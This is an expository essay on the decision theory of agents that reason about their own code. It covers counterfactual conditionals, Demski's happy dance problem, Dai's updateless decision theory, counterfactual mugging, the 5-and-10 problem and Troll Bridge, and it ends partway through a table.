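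Lewis and Stalnaker disagreed about whether one of the two must always be true. Stalnaker accepted this principle, which philosophers call *conditional excluded middle*. Lewis rejected it, using Quine's example of the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian. It seems wrong to say that if they had been compatriots, Bizet would have been Italian, and just as wrong to say that he wouldn't have been. Stalnaker replied that similarity is vague in such cases, and that each way of making it precise makes one of the two answers true.

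The four-world model needs Stalnaker's principle. Without it there could be a fifth world, in which no money appears and there is no fact about what the agent would have done if it had. Suppose every no-money world were like that. M□→H would then be true only where the money appears and the agent dances, so supposing M□→H would make the money certain. The agent would compare $900 with $1,000 and rightly keep still. But in the transparent Newcomb's problem it would compare $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and take both boxes. The conditional would fail there because it is true in none of the worlds without money, whereas the material conditional fails because it is true in all of them.

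Stalnaker's principle is easy to defend when the counterfactual is about a deterministic program that always returns an output. Such a program returns exactly one output on each input, so for any given output, it either would return that output or would not. The principle is harder to defend for an agent that tosses a coin whenever it sees money. If no money appears, the agent doesn't toss the coin, and there may be no fact about how the coin would have landed.

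*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) describes a long dispute over cases of this kind. The computer scientist Judea Pearl adds unobserved variables to a model until it is deterministic, so that every counterfactual has a definite answer. The statistician Philip Dawid objects that these variables often correspond to nothing real, and that the counterfactuals are then meaningless. Beckers agrees with Dawid about the variables but still assigns probabilities to the counterfactuals, provided the model includes all relevant causes. He considers such a complete model feasible for some systems, including computer programs, since people built them. Dawid's objection hardly applies to a deterministic agent, because the extra variable is the response that its code produces.

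### Which worlds are closest?

Unlike Lewis's and Stalnaker's operators, Demski's does not use a ranking of worlds by similarity. This matters in the transparent game when a two-boxer sees an empty box and we ask what would have happened if the box had been full. We could keep the agent as it is and suppose that Omega made one of her rare mistakes, in which case the agent would have taken both boxes. Or we could suppose that Omega was right as usual, so the agent must have been a one-boxer and would have left the $1,000.

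The second way of reasoning is called *backtracking* because it runs from the supposed event back to its causes. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, Stern (2016) illustrates the distinction with football coach Pete Carroll, whose team lost the Super Bowl after he called a pass on its last attacking play. Carroll could ask what would have had to happen earlier in the game for him to call a run. But if he wants to call better plays in future, he should hold the earlier events fixed and ask what a run would have led to.

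Likewise, the agent has to hold its code fixed and change only the input. If it backtracked, it would count every empty-box world as one in which it would have left the $1,000. It would then value one-boxing at about $498,000 and two-boxing at $1,001,000, so it would take both boxes. Demski rules out backtracking by explaining that the operator is about what the agent's code does. Modus ponens does not rule it out, because it applies only where the box is in fact full.

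Modus ponens can also fail when the second half of a counterfactual is another counterfactual, which matters for agents that act more than once. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Rachel Briggs, a captain orders a loyal and accurate soldier to shoot a prisoner, and the prisoner dies. It seems true that if the soldier had shot, then even if the captain hadn't given the order, the prisoner would have died. The soldier did shoot, but it does not follow that the prisoner would have died without the order, because a loyal soldier would not have fired. Stern adds that merging the two "ifs" into one can change the meaning in causal models. The happy dance has only one "if", but for a longer sequence of choices, it is safer to put the whole history of observations into a single condition from the start.

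### Potential outcomes

When a patient takes a drug, we see how she does with it but not how she would have done without it. Statisticians call the two results her *potential outcomes* and treat the unseen one as missing data. In the happy dance, the agent's response to money is a potential outcome, and it is missing whenever no money appears.

Modus ponens also has a counterpart here. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, represents an agent's situation by a set of equations in which each variable depends on its causes. To find out what would have happened if a variable had taken some value, one deletes its equation, sets it to that value and solves the rest. Write V₂(v₁) for the value that V₂ would have if V₁ were set to v₁. The *consistency* rule is then

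V₁ = v₁ ⇒ V₂(v₁) = V₂

In words, setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing else. Let V₁ be what the agent observes and V₂ what it does. Then M□→H means that V₂(M) = H. If this holds and the agent observes M, the rule makes its actual action the same as V₂(M), so it dances. Conversely, if the agent observes M and dances, the rule implies that V₂(M) = H. Sjölander finds the same principle, stated in terms of closest worlds, in a 1978 paper by the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper.

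Statisticians often also assume *ignorability*, because consistency does not determine how the potential outcomes relate to who gets the drug. *Causal predictive inference and target trial emulation* (2022) defines it as each potential outcome being independent of the treatment, given the patient's recorded characteristics. Assigning the drug by coin toss would guarantee this. In the unlinked model, the money is like a drug assigned that way. The agent dances in 80% of the cases where money appears, and it is disposed to dance in 80% of all cases.

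Omega is more like a doctor who gives the drug only to patients she expects to respond well. Their results make the drug look better than it would be if everyone took it. The same happens in the linked model, where the agent still dances in 80% of the cases with money but is disposed to dance in only 44% of cases overall. An agent that estimated its own disposition from the cases with money would badly overestimate how often it is disposed to dance.

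### Does the operator duplicate causal reasoning?

The operator may not be needed, since causal modelling has such a close parallel. The reader who had proposed a causal model of the happy dance suspected that observation counterfactuals would, on close examination, turn out to duplicate causal reasoning.

Demski answered that it is not obvious what "following a policy" means in such a model. Causal decision theorists evaluate an action by setting a variable to a fixed value. A policy can't be a fixed value of the action variable, because it prescribes different actions in different worlds. One can instead change the probabilities of the actions given each observation, but that is Garrabrant's earlier method, which takes both boxes in the transparent game. Making the same change to the copy inside Omega as well requires knowing where the copies are, and Demski offered observation counterfactuals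 as a less magical way to handle this. The reader agreed that a causal agent should think of these counterfactuals as a strategy, meaning a mapping from its information to its actions.

Later causal models make the policy a variable of its own. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) adds a variable for the agent's decision rule and lets the way the predictor makes her prediction depend on it. Sjölander's model of the ordinary Newcomb's problem has a variable for the decision theory that the agent follows, with an arrow from it to the prediction. If Δ is how much more likely the predictor is to expect two-boxing from a causal agent than from an evidential one, then the causal agent does better only if

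Δ < (small prize) / (large prize)

With $1,000 and $1,000,000, this means a Δ below 0.001. If a predictor is right about both kinds of agent with probability p, then Δ = 2p − 1, so the threshold is 50.05% accuracy, the same point at which the evidential and causal calculations begin to give different recommendations. Sjölander includes the arrow because he interprets the story as requiring it, but the model does not determine Δ, so whoever uses the model has to decide how strong the effect is.

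The reader was therefore largely right about the happy dance and Newcomb's problem, where a causal model with a suitable policy variable can do everything the operator does. But the operator does not require a causal model. Park, Yang and Icard (2026), in *Counterfactual spaces*, argue that counterfactuals are separate from interventions and can be used without them. They place the actual world and a hypothetical one in a single probability space, where the joint probabilities determine how much the two worlds have in common, from nothing to everything. One can read the four-world table this way, with each row pairing what happens with what the agent would do on seeing money. An agent could therefore believe that its disposition and the money are correlated without any view about which causes which. The agent still needs the joint probabilities, which Park and colleagues leave to whoever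 builds the space.

Demski expressed a similar reservation when he introduced the operator. He wrote that it is unclear where the beliefs about the correlation come from, which makes the counterfactuals "almost as mysterious" as a policy variable with every probability filled in by hand. For the happy dance, the difference between the two can be stated fairly exactly. A policy variable with two values, combined with the three original worlds, gives six combinations. Modus ponens rules out two of them: the policy is to dance but the agent sees money and keeps still, or the policy is to keep still but the agent sees money and dances. Anyone filling in the six by hand would presumably have given those two a probability of zero anyway. The other four can have any probabilities that add up to 1.

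Demski still thought the operator captured something nontrivial about the structure of the reasoning. In a later, more critical comment, he wrote that updateless decision theory becomes simple and well defined only if one assumes a basic "policy" object with known probabilistic relationships to everything else, and that this leaves unanswered where the information comes from. In the linked model, money is five times as likely to appear for an agent disposed to dance as for one disposed to keep still, and the rules for □→ do not explain why.

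## What does a logical statement about the program's output say?

In Dai's notation, S('M')='H' is a mathematical statement that the program S returns 'H' on input 'M'. Like a claim about the answer to a long sum, it is true or false whether or not anyone runs the program. If the world is also a program, and some of its steps depend on what S returns, then anyone able to analyze the world's code can work out the connection between the agent's policy and the money.

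Dai built a decision theory on this idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). The agent knows its own source code, S, and receives an input X, a string containing all its memories and everything it senses. It has to choose an output string Y. "Run S" is no answer, because the question is what S should be in the first place. The agent instead asks what would follow if S returned Y on input X and not some other string Z:

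1. The designer lists the *world programs* that the agent cares about. Each describes a way the universe might be, and some of them call S.
2. The designer assigns utilities to the *execution histories* of these programs, which are records of everything that happens as they run.
3. On receiving X, the agent takes each possible output Y in turn, supposes that S(X)=Y, and assigns a probability to every combination of execution histories. Dai calls whatever produces these probabilities the agent's "mathematical intuition".
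4. The agent returns the output with the highest expected utility.

McAllister treats the mathematical intuition as a function. Write I(X, Y, E) for the probability of the execution histories E if the agent returns Y on input X. Then

EU(Y) = Σ I(X, Y, E) × U(E)

with the sum running over all combinations of histories.

For the happy dance, the world program could toss a fair coin. On heads it puts out the money, runs S on 'M', and scores $900 if S returns 'H' and $1,000 if S returns 'stay'. On tails it scores nothing. If the agent supposes each output in turn, it gets the correct expected values, $450 for dancing and $500 for keeping still. The calculation doesn't use the agent's expectation that it would dance, which misled it when it used the material conditional. Replacing the coin toss with a step in which Omega predicts what S will return on seeing a full box gives the transparent Newcomb's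 problem.

Dai left two large problems open. One is how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. The other is how to specify the mathematical intuition that the design requires.

### Consequences without a call

Suppose S returns Y on input X. A world program that calls S with input X then receives Y, and one can trace the rest of its run from there. Dai calls the results *computational consequences*. A program can also depend on S without calling it, by calling a different program, S′, that always returns the same output as S on the same input. S′ may have a different author and share no code with S, but if S returns Y on input X, S′ must too. Dai calls the results of this kind of dependence *logical consequences*. S′ might also match S only partly, by agreeing with it on certain inputs or returning just the first bit of S's output.

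So Dai's agent, unlike Barnett's, would count the output of a twin program that another student wrote independently.

Logical consequences can be hard to see. *Embedded Agency* describes an imaginary gamer called Alexei who can hold entire video games in his mind. Alexei may not know which game he is playing, but for any given game he knows what every sequence of button presses would produce, and he never has to think about his own brain. Dai's agent has neither advantage. It could have the full text of Omega's program and still be unsure whether the output will match its own. This is *logical uncertainty*, or uncertainty about facts that already follow from what one knows. Dai considered it an open problem and assumed for the time being that the mathematical intuition would deal with it. (Researchers later developed logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical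 sentences and improve them over time.)

### Counterfactual mugging

Dai's first worked example is *counterfactual mugging*, which has the same structure as the psychologist's coin toss. The agent starts with $100. If a fair coin lands heads, Omega asks for the $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that it would have paid on heads. The world program therefore depends on S in two places, once through the agent's answer and once through the prediction:

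| Coin | Average balance if S('heads')='pay' | Average balance if S('heads')='refuse' |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads | $0 | $100 |
| Tails | $100 + $10,000q | $100 + $10,000q′ |

Here q is the probability that Omega predicts payment if S pays, and q′ is the probability that she predicts payment if S refuses. Averaging over the coin gives

paying: 50 + 5,000q

refusing: 100 + 5,000q′

so the agent should pay if q is greater than q′ by more than 0.01. That threshold is the payment divided by the prize. If Omega is equally accurate about agents that pay and agents that refuse, she needs to be right just over 50.5% of the time. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, use a version with a $10 payment and a $100 prize, for which the difference has to exceed 0.1 and the accuracy 55%.

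If Omega predicts by running S, then q is 1 and q′ is 0, so paying is worth $5,050 and refusing is worth $100. If she uses another method, the agent has to examine her program and judge how closely its output follows that of S. In Dai's example, the mathematical intuition simply outputs a large enough difference between q and q′. The design specifies how to use q and q′ but not how to find them. Whether Omega's computation actually tracks S is a separate question.

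The agent pays even though it knows from its input that the coin landed heads. An agent that updated on this would discard the tails run and compare $0 with $100, but Dai's agent keeps both runs. It can ignore any world program that neither calls it with its current input nor depends on its output in some other way, since its choice makes no difference there. In ordinary cases, this has the same effect as updating. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red balls and five white ones. The agent sees which balls have been drawn so far and states the probability that the next is red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual colour. The agent responds to a given sequence only in runs that begin with that sequence, so it can ignore the other runs when choosing that response. After two red balls, the best answer is 3/8, the same as for an agent that updated.

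### Choosing every output at once

The 2009 design chooses an output for one input at a time, so its choices can be poorly coordinated. Dai corrected this in 2010. Demski and colleagues give an example in which an agent presses a red or a green button. Someone then erases its memory, tells it this is its second turn, and asks it to press again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these rules throughout.

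The two turns have different inputs, so supposing an output for one does not determine the output for the other. Let g be the agent's probability that it presses green on its other turn. Pressing green is worth 10g and pressing red is worth 5(1 − g), so the agent presses red whenever g is below one third. An agent that expects to press red both times will do so and get $5, when it could have had $10. If the two turns had the same input, this problem would not arise, because a single output would determine both presses.

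The corrected theory, UDT1.1, compares whole input-output mappings. The mathematical intuition now gives the probability of the execution histories for each mapping f, and the agent maximises

EU(f) = Σ I(f, E) × U(E)

before looking up its input in the best mapping. For the buttons, the four mappings are worth $10, $5, $0 and $0, so it chooses green on both turns.

However, the search is much larger. With two outputs and only 20 possible inputs, there are more than a million mappings. Demski and colleagues also think it unrealistic for a powerful agent to settle all its responses in one computation, because new situations will require new thinking. They find the earlier version more promising in this respect, but to prove their results about it, they have to assume that coordination failures like the one with the buttons don't happen.

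In logical notation, a policy is a conjunction with one statement for each input. "Dance only on seeing money" becomes

S('M')='H' and S('N')='stay'

For the happy dance, S('M')='H' is enough.

### All but one are false

Only one row of the policy table describes S, so all but one of these conjunctions are mathematically false. To evaluate the false ones, the agent needs *logical counterfactuals*, which are suppositions that a fixed computation has an output it does not have.

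Conditional probability fails once the agent has worked out what it will do. If it knows that S('M')='stay', then S('M')='H' has probability zero, and conditioning on it is undefined. Leaving a little uncertainty avoids this problem, but the results can still be misleading. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to take a bad action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays strike its hardware. Conditional on taking the best action, it has probably suffered a fault and would pay a significant sum to have itself reset. The best action therefore looks worse than it is, because the agent's estimate includes the effects of the fault.

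Logical implication has a different defect, which comes from the material conditional. If S('M')='stay', then "if S('M')='H', the agent gets a million dollars" is true, and so is "if S('M')='H', the agent gets nothing". An agent that can prove that S does not return 'H' can prove both. This is the *principle of explosion*, by which anything follows from a contradiction. With M⊃H, the problem arose only in worlds without money, but here it affects every policy except the one the agent actually has.

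An agent that has not yet worked out its own policy can avoid this. In Demski and colleagues' formulas, the agent conditions on a sentence in its internal language that means something like "I do a". Someone who knew the agent's policy would regard that sentence as a contradiction or a tautology, but it is neither to an agent that doesn't know its own policy in detail. The calculation therefore depends on this ignorance, which is awkward for an agent that is supposed to reason about its own code.

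### Five dollars or ten

*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a version of updateless decision theory, developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that uses proofs in place of probabilities. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that is strong enough to prove facts about programs. The procedure takes the possible outcomes in order from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks each action for a proof that taking the action implies the outcome, and it returns the first action for which it finds one. No real computer could always determine whether a proof exists, but the procedure is meant as a definition of the best choice rather than a practical algorithm.

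Suppose the agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The copy always does the same as the agent, so there is no proof that either action leads to 3. There is a proof that cooperating leads to 2, so the agent cooperates. Garrabrant's method would require the agent to know in advance where its copy is, but here the agent finds the copy in the code as part of the proof.

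But an agent that acts on proofs about itself can go wrong in a very simple choice, which researchers call the *5-and-10 problem*. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its utility is the amount it takes. In one version, it takes the $10 unless PA proves the following sentence, in which case it takes the $5:

C: If the agent takes the $5, it gets 5, and if it takes the $10, it gets 0.

This looks like a harmless precaution. The agent prefers the larger bill by default and gives it up only on proof that it would get nothing. Yet it takes the $5:

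1. Suppose that PA proves C. Then the agent takes the $5.
2. It gets 5, so the first half of C is true.
3. It does not take the $10, so the second half of C is also true, because its "if" part is false.
4. Therefore, if PA proves C, then C is true.

PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if PA proves C, then C". *Löb's theorem* states that whenever PA proves "if PA proves S, then S" for a sentence S, it also proves S. So PA proves C, and the agent does not take the $10. The theorem is surprising because it implies that PA can prove that a sentence is true if provable only when PA proves the sentence anyway. When S is a contradiction, this is Gödel's theorem that PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

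The agent never believes anything false. "If the agent takes the $10, it gets 0" is true as a material conditional, but only because the agent relies on it and takes the $5. The agent is stuck at a bad fixed point, like the happy dancer that was nearly certain it would dance.

Soares and Fallenstein's procedure gets the $10 because it starts with the best outcome. It immediately finds a proof that taking the $10 leads to 10, so it stops before searching for an action that leads to 0. They cite a more general argument by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen for the case where the procedure is choosing for itself. Suppose PA proved that the agent does not take some action. PA would then also prove that this action leads to the best outcome on the list, since anything follows from a false supposition. The procedure would have to return either that action, which would contradict the proof, or another action that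 PA proves to lead to the same outcome. So if PA is consistent, a misleading proof never leaves the agent with a worse outcome.

The protection disappears when the procedure evaluates some other program. Suppose the options High, Med and Low lead to outcomes 3, 2 and 1, and the program under study always returns Low. PA proves that this program does not return Med, so it also proves that returning Med would lead to 3. If the procedure evaluates Med before High, it identifies Med as the best option. Soares and Fallenstein take seriously the objection that the question is at fault, because a program that always returns Low is not choosing anything. They ask how complex an algorithm has to be before it counts as an agent, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would qualify.

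In a game devised by Vladimir Slepnev, the agent's skill at proving things works against it. The agent and a human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The human reasons that such a powerful predictor will adapt to any number, and writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1.

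### The chicken rule

The *chicken rule* is a more direct defence against misleading proofs. If the agent proves that it will not take an action, it takes that action at once. PA therefore cannot prove that the agent will avoid an action unless PA is inconsistent. Without such a proof, the agent cannot use explosion to derive absurd consequences.

In the 5-and-10 problem, the chicken rule blocks the first step of the argument. PA can prove from the problem description that taking the $10 leads to 10. If PA also proved C, the statement that taking the $10 leads to 0, it would prove that the agent does not take the $10. The chicken rule would then make the agent take the $10, so a proof of C no longer leads to the agent taking the $5.

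*Troll Bridge*, an essay by Demski, lists three variants of the rule for agents that use probabilities. The agent can take any action to which it gives probability zero, take any action whose probability falls below some small threshold, or explore by occasionally acting at random. The first ensures that conditional probabilities are always defined. The other two also give the agent some experience of every action on which to base its estimates.

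### Troll Bridge

This defence fails in the problem the essay is named after, and Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as faulty logic. Crossing safely is worth +10, being blown up is worth −10, and staying off the bridge is worth 0.

In the purely logical version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The agent looks for the action with the highest utility it can prove, and stays off the bridge in a tie. It is no surprise that such an agent doesn't cross, since PA cannot prove its own consistency and the agent therefore has no proof that the bridge is safe. But the agent also proves that the bridge would blow up:

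1. Suppose that PA proves that crossing leads to −10, and that the agent crosses anyway.
2. Given how it chooses, the agent must also have a proof that crossing leads to 0 or +10.
3. PA then proves two different utilities for an action that the agent takes, so PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does lead to −10.

So if PA proves that crossing leads to −10, then crossing leads to −10. PA can also prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing leads to −10.

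A version with probabilities makes the agent's mistake worse. The agent crosses if it assigns probability zero to crossing, stays off if it assigns probability zero to staying off, and otherwise maximises expected utility. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first clause, the chicken rule. Suppose the agent is certain that crossing leads to −10 but still crosses. It can't have crossed to maximise expected utility, so it must have crossed because of the chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge. The agent is therefore certain, by Löb's theorem, that crossing leads to −10.

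An agent that weighed the risks would cross, because it would think its logic very unlikely to be inconsistent. This agent is sure that the bridge will blow up if it crosses, so it would stay off even if the explosion lowered its utility by only 0.000001.

One reader objected that the proof fails if the agent crosses in a tie. Demski replied that the troll can also blow up the bridge when the agent crosses because of a tie, and then the proof works again. Another reader thought the agent's reasoning was sane: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I have proved my own consistency, so I am inconsistent and had better not cross. Demski agreed that the reasoning was not obviously pathological but compared it to choosing a chess move. A player who thinks "I would have to be mad to play that, so I'd play the rest of the game badly too" might reject a good move. That judgment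 would be circular, since the move would look mad only because the player avoids it.

Experience doesn't necessarily help. Demski describes an agent that faces the bridge many times, explores occasionally, and gradually learns mathematical facts. It may cross safely for a long time, getting +10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops. An agent that learned only from rewards, without reasoning about itself, could keep crossing if it started out optimistic enough.

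The chicken rule therefore blocks one kind of misleading proof but makes another possible. Demski does not think we can drop the rule, because the proofs it blocks are much more common than the ones it makes possible. The remaining options are to accept that some problems are too hard for agents that reason logically about themselves, or to find another way to reject bad proofs, which might require a full account of logical counterfactuals.

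### Reasoning from the impossible

The other attempt that Soares and Fallenstein describe uses a diagram instead of implications. As in the diagrams of causal decision theory, arrows show what depends on what, and a single node represents the output of the agent's algorithm. Arrows lead from this node to everything that depends on the output, including the action of any copy of the agent. To evaluate an output, the agent sets the node to that value and follows the arrows. Setting the node contradicts nothing, because the diagram leaves out the steps by which the algorithm reaches its output.

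The difficulty is drawing the diagram, because the agent has to recognise its own algorithm even when someone has written it in another programming language or disguised it. The agent also has to represent partial dependence. Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma the opponent does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. If the diagram has a node for this randomness, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent should still cooperate. But an opponent might use an imperfect model of the agent that never refers to the agent's algorithm. Soares and Fallenstein know of no general rule for how changing one logical fact should affect another, and without one the agent can't tell where to draw the arrows.

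Philosophers call conditionals whose "if" part is impossible *counterpossibles*. Some of them seem sensible. Soares and Fallenstein mention the claim P = NP, which roughly means that any problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. If P = NP were true, the cryptography that protects the internet would fail. That conditional would still sound right if somebody proved that P and NP differ.

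On Lewis's and Stalnaker's accounts, however, every counterpossible is true, because there is no possible world where its antecedent is true. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen, 2026) gives two examples about the philosopher Thomas Hobbes: "If Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured" and "If Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised." Both are true on these accounts, but only the second sounds true.

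A common remedy is to add impossible worlds, in which the impossible supposition holds. Huang and Wen divide these into layers, because some impossible suppositions leave logic intact. For example, gold necessarily has atomic number 79, but if it had atomic number 50, it would still be a metal. Their system puts such suppositions in worlds that obey classical logic. It puts squaring the circle, which they count as logically impossible, in "anti-logical" worlds, where the truth of a complex sentence no longer depends on its parts. In those worlds, "A or B" can be false even though A is true.

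A *selection function* picks out certain worlds where the "if" part of a conditional is true, and the conditional is true if the "then" part holds in all of them. In the basic system, SCP, the function may pick out no worlds, which would make the conditional true by default. The extended system, SCP1, requires at least one, so the claim about the sick children can be false.

This logic blocks explosion, so it removes the immediate cause of trouble in the 5-and-10 problem. An agent could accept "if I took the $10, I would get 10" and reject "if I took the $10, I would get 0" even after proving that it will take the $5. But the logic would equally allow it to accept the second and reject the first. If a false statement about S's output is like squaring the circle, its consequences depend on the anti-logical worlds, which the model's builder can fill in almost at will. The builder could instead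 place S('M')='H' in a world with classical logic, but would then have to decide which part of the arithmetic describing how S runs is false there.

The rules of SCP and SCP1 also do not guarantee modus ponens for the new conditional. The selection function can leave out the actual world even when the supposition is true there, so an agent could be wrong about the payoff of its actual policy. An extra rule that always includes the actual world in such cases would fix this, but no comparably simple rule is available for policies the agent does not have. Soares and Fallenstein asked in 2015 which laws of logic fail when a deterministic algorithm returns something other than its actual output, and how the failure affects other statements, though they were not sure the question was meaningful.

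Schwarz's proposal avoids the question by having the agent suppose that it is a different kind of agent. In code, the agent would be uncertain which program it is running, and each policy would correspond to a different program. The agent would suppose that its program is not S, and S('M')='H' would stay false.

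## Do the two notations say the same thing?

In a comment under *The Happy Dance Problem*, Dai said he was confused about why Demski needed a new symbol, because he would have written M□→H as S('M')='H'. He had conjectured that an agent could condition on this statement as it would on any other logical statement, once someone had solved logical uncertainty. He also wondered whether Demski intended the operator for difficulties that had come up since 2009, such as Agent Simulates Predictor, a problem in which the agent can compute the prediction for itself.

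His comment, the only one under that copy of the post, got no reply. In the longer discussion under another copy, the closest thing to an answer is a remark Demski made to a different reader. He wrote that the basic point of *The Happy Dance Problem* is that updateless decision theory is complicated to specify even with classical Bayesian probability and no logical uncertainty. Dai had relied on a future theory of logical uncertainty to make his notation work.

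### When the values agree

Whichever notation the agent uses, it calculates the same expected utilities, provided that its program controls what it does. The assumption that links the two notations is:

If M occurs, the agent runs S on 'M' and carries out the output.

In a world with money, S('M')='H' is then true exactly when the agent dances, and so is M□→H, by the rules for the operator. The two statements can therefore differ only in worlds without money. Let q again be the probability that no money appears and the statement is true. With the original probabilities of the happy dance, q alone determines the value of each policy in either notation. An agent that replaced M□→H with S('M')='H' throughout its beliefs, and kept all the probabilities the same, would make the same choices.

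Equal values do not guarantee that the statements are equivalent. Suppose q is 0.4 for both. The worlds without money have a total probability of 0.5, so the two statements must both be true in worlds with a total probability of at least 0.3, but they could disagree in the remaining 0.2. To rule this out, the linking assumption has to include the counterfactual claim that if the money had appeared, the agent would have run S on 'M' and carried out the output. M□→H and S('M')='H' are then true in the same worlds.

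The assumption can fail in ordinary ways. For example, a robot might have a leg fault that would stop it from dancing one time in ten, whatever S returns. If the money appears half the time regardless, the robot expects 0.5 × (0.9 × $900 + 0.1 × $1,000) = $455 supposing S('M')='H', but only $450 supposing M□→H, because M□→H and M together imply that it dances. Demski explains the operator as "what the agent's code will do on different inputs", but his rule of inference lets us infer that the robot dances. When its legs fail, the code returns 'H' and there is no dance. So Demski needs the linking assumption as much as Dai does.

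The notations can also be hard to match when one event corresponds to many input strings. In Dai's theory, the input string contains everything the agent remembers and senses, so many strings could record the appearance of money. If S returns 'H' on the strings that record a sunny day and 'stay' on the rest, then whether M□→H is true on a day without money depends on which string the agent would have received. The happy dance example avoids this problem because it has only one string, 'M', for the event M.

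### This program, or whatever program I run

The notations differ in where the probabilities in these calculations come from. If the number on my ticket is 17, then "17 is prime" and "the number on my ticket is prime" are true for the same reason, but someone who knew all of arithmetic could still doubt the second if they hadn't looked at the ticket.

S('M')='H' has two readings of this kind. In one, "S" names a particular program with a fixed text, so the statement is true or false as a matter of logic, like "17 is prime". Classical Bayesian probability requires every logical truth to have probability 1, so it describes a reasoner who knows all logical consequences. If S('M') returns 'stay', such a reasoner gives S('M')='H' probability 0 and therefore cannot condition on it.

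The prior in the happy dance doesn't fit this reading. If the agent knew that it ran S, knew everything that followed from the text of S, and accepted the linking assumption, it would be certain of its response to money, so P(H | M) would be 0 or 1. Demski set it at 0.8. An agent with a deterministic program can have that belief only if it doesn't know which program it runs or hasn't worked out what the program does.

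"S" can also be short for "whatever program I run". Suppose the agent has fully analysed program D, which returns 'H' on 'M', and program K, which returns 'stay', but is unsure which of them it is running. Its probability for "whatever program I run outputs 'H' on 'M'" is then its probability of running D. Let this be 4/9, and let the money appear with probability 0.9 for agents that run D and 0.18 for agents that run K. These are the linked model's figures, so dancing is worth $810 and keeping still is worth $180. The agent might be running either program, so it never has to suppose anything impossible.

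| Statement | Probability for a reasoner who knows all logical consequences | What would settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This program S outputs 'H' on 'M' | 0 or 1 | Running S on 'M', or a proof |
| Whatever program I run outputs 'H' on 'M' | Anything from 0 to 1 | Learning which program I run |
| M□→H | Anything from 0 to 1 | Seeing money and how the agent responds |

This may be why Demski needed a new symbol, although he did not give it as his reason. According to *The Happy Dance Problem*, researchers had been trying to work out a logical version of updateless reasoning since the invention of logical induction, hoping to copy the success of the ordinary Bayesian version, which they thought was simple. At a research retreat in the summer of 2017, they discovered that the Bayesian version was also hard to define. In the Bayesian setting, S('M')='H' on its first reading cannot be used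 to compare policies because its probability is already 0 or 1, but M□→H can have a probability of 0.8 even if logical uncertainty is unsolved.

The second reading of S('M')='H' would have served the same purpose, and it is probably the best translation of M□→H into Dai's terms. But Dai's original agent knows its own source code, so its uncertainty has to be about what a known program computes. The first reading is therefore the relevant one for that agent.

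### Is there a fact about the case that never happens?

In April 2020 Demski discussed this notation with another researcher, Jessica Taylor, who wanted to do without logical counterfactuals. Taylor imagined a robot that learns that its source code is a program called A. It takes action X, and later it runs A on the same observations and finds that A returns X. When it acted, the robot had felt that it could take action Y instead. But a world in which A returns Y contradicts itself, so if the robot reasons about that world far enough, it can prove any statement.

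One alternative Taylor offered is *counterfactual nonrealism*, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. There are only the actions it takes and the observations it gets. Before acting, the agent doesn't know what it will do, so it can ask what each action would guarantee, using material conditionals such as "if I take X, I get at least $10". Once it knows its action, the conditionals about the other actions are all trivially true and no longer useful. The drawback Taylor saw is that a choice still open for one agent may be settled for another that has computed for longer, so it is hard for either to judge whether the other chose well.

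Demski replied that the happy dance shows why an agent shouldn't condition on material conditionals. Taylor answered that an agent considering a dance should already have updated on seeing the money. This works because M⊃H is equivalent to H once M is certain, so the agent compares $900 with $1,000 and doesn't dance. Demski agreed that this avoided the problem, but he still thought the material conditional was the wrong thing to condition on. The agent also no longer chooses updatelessly, and Taylor acknowledged that such an agent is inconsistent over time in counterfactual mugging, since it would want to pay before the toss but refuse after it.

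Demski considered treating the action as a function of the observation, written A(obs)=act, where A is now any agent's program. This is Dai's notation with different letters. It avoids the mistake in the happy dance, but Demski thought that anyone who uses it already believes in counterfactuals of a sort. Taylor disagreed, and classed conditioning on A(obs)=act as a conditional rather than a counterfactual. Taylor illustrated the difference with a standard pair of examples. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is a conditional, and most people accept it because somebody certainly killed Kennedy. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else would have" is a counterfactual, and is far more doubtful.

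To support his claim, Demski suggested a test, which counts a counterfactual as "real" if it can be true or false whether or not its condition is met. In one case of counterfactual mugging, the coin has landed on the side where Omega asks for nothing, but the agent doesn't yet know whether it will get the prize. A realist thinks there is a fact about whether the agent would have paid if the coin had landed the other way, and that Omega is trying to determine it. A nonrealist thinks the only fact is how Omega computes her answer, and that there is no correct way to compute it.

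Suppose that the agent knows no money has appeared. The test then gives these results:

| General form | In the happy dance | With M known to be false | Can it still be true or false? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| obs→act | M⊃H | Always true | No |
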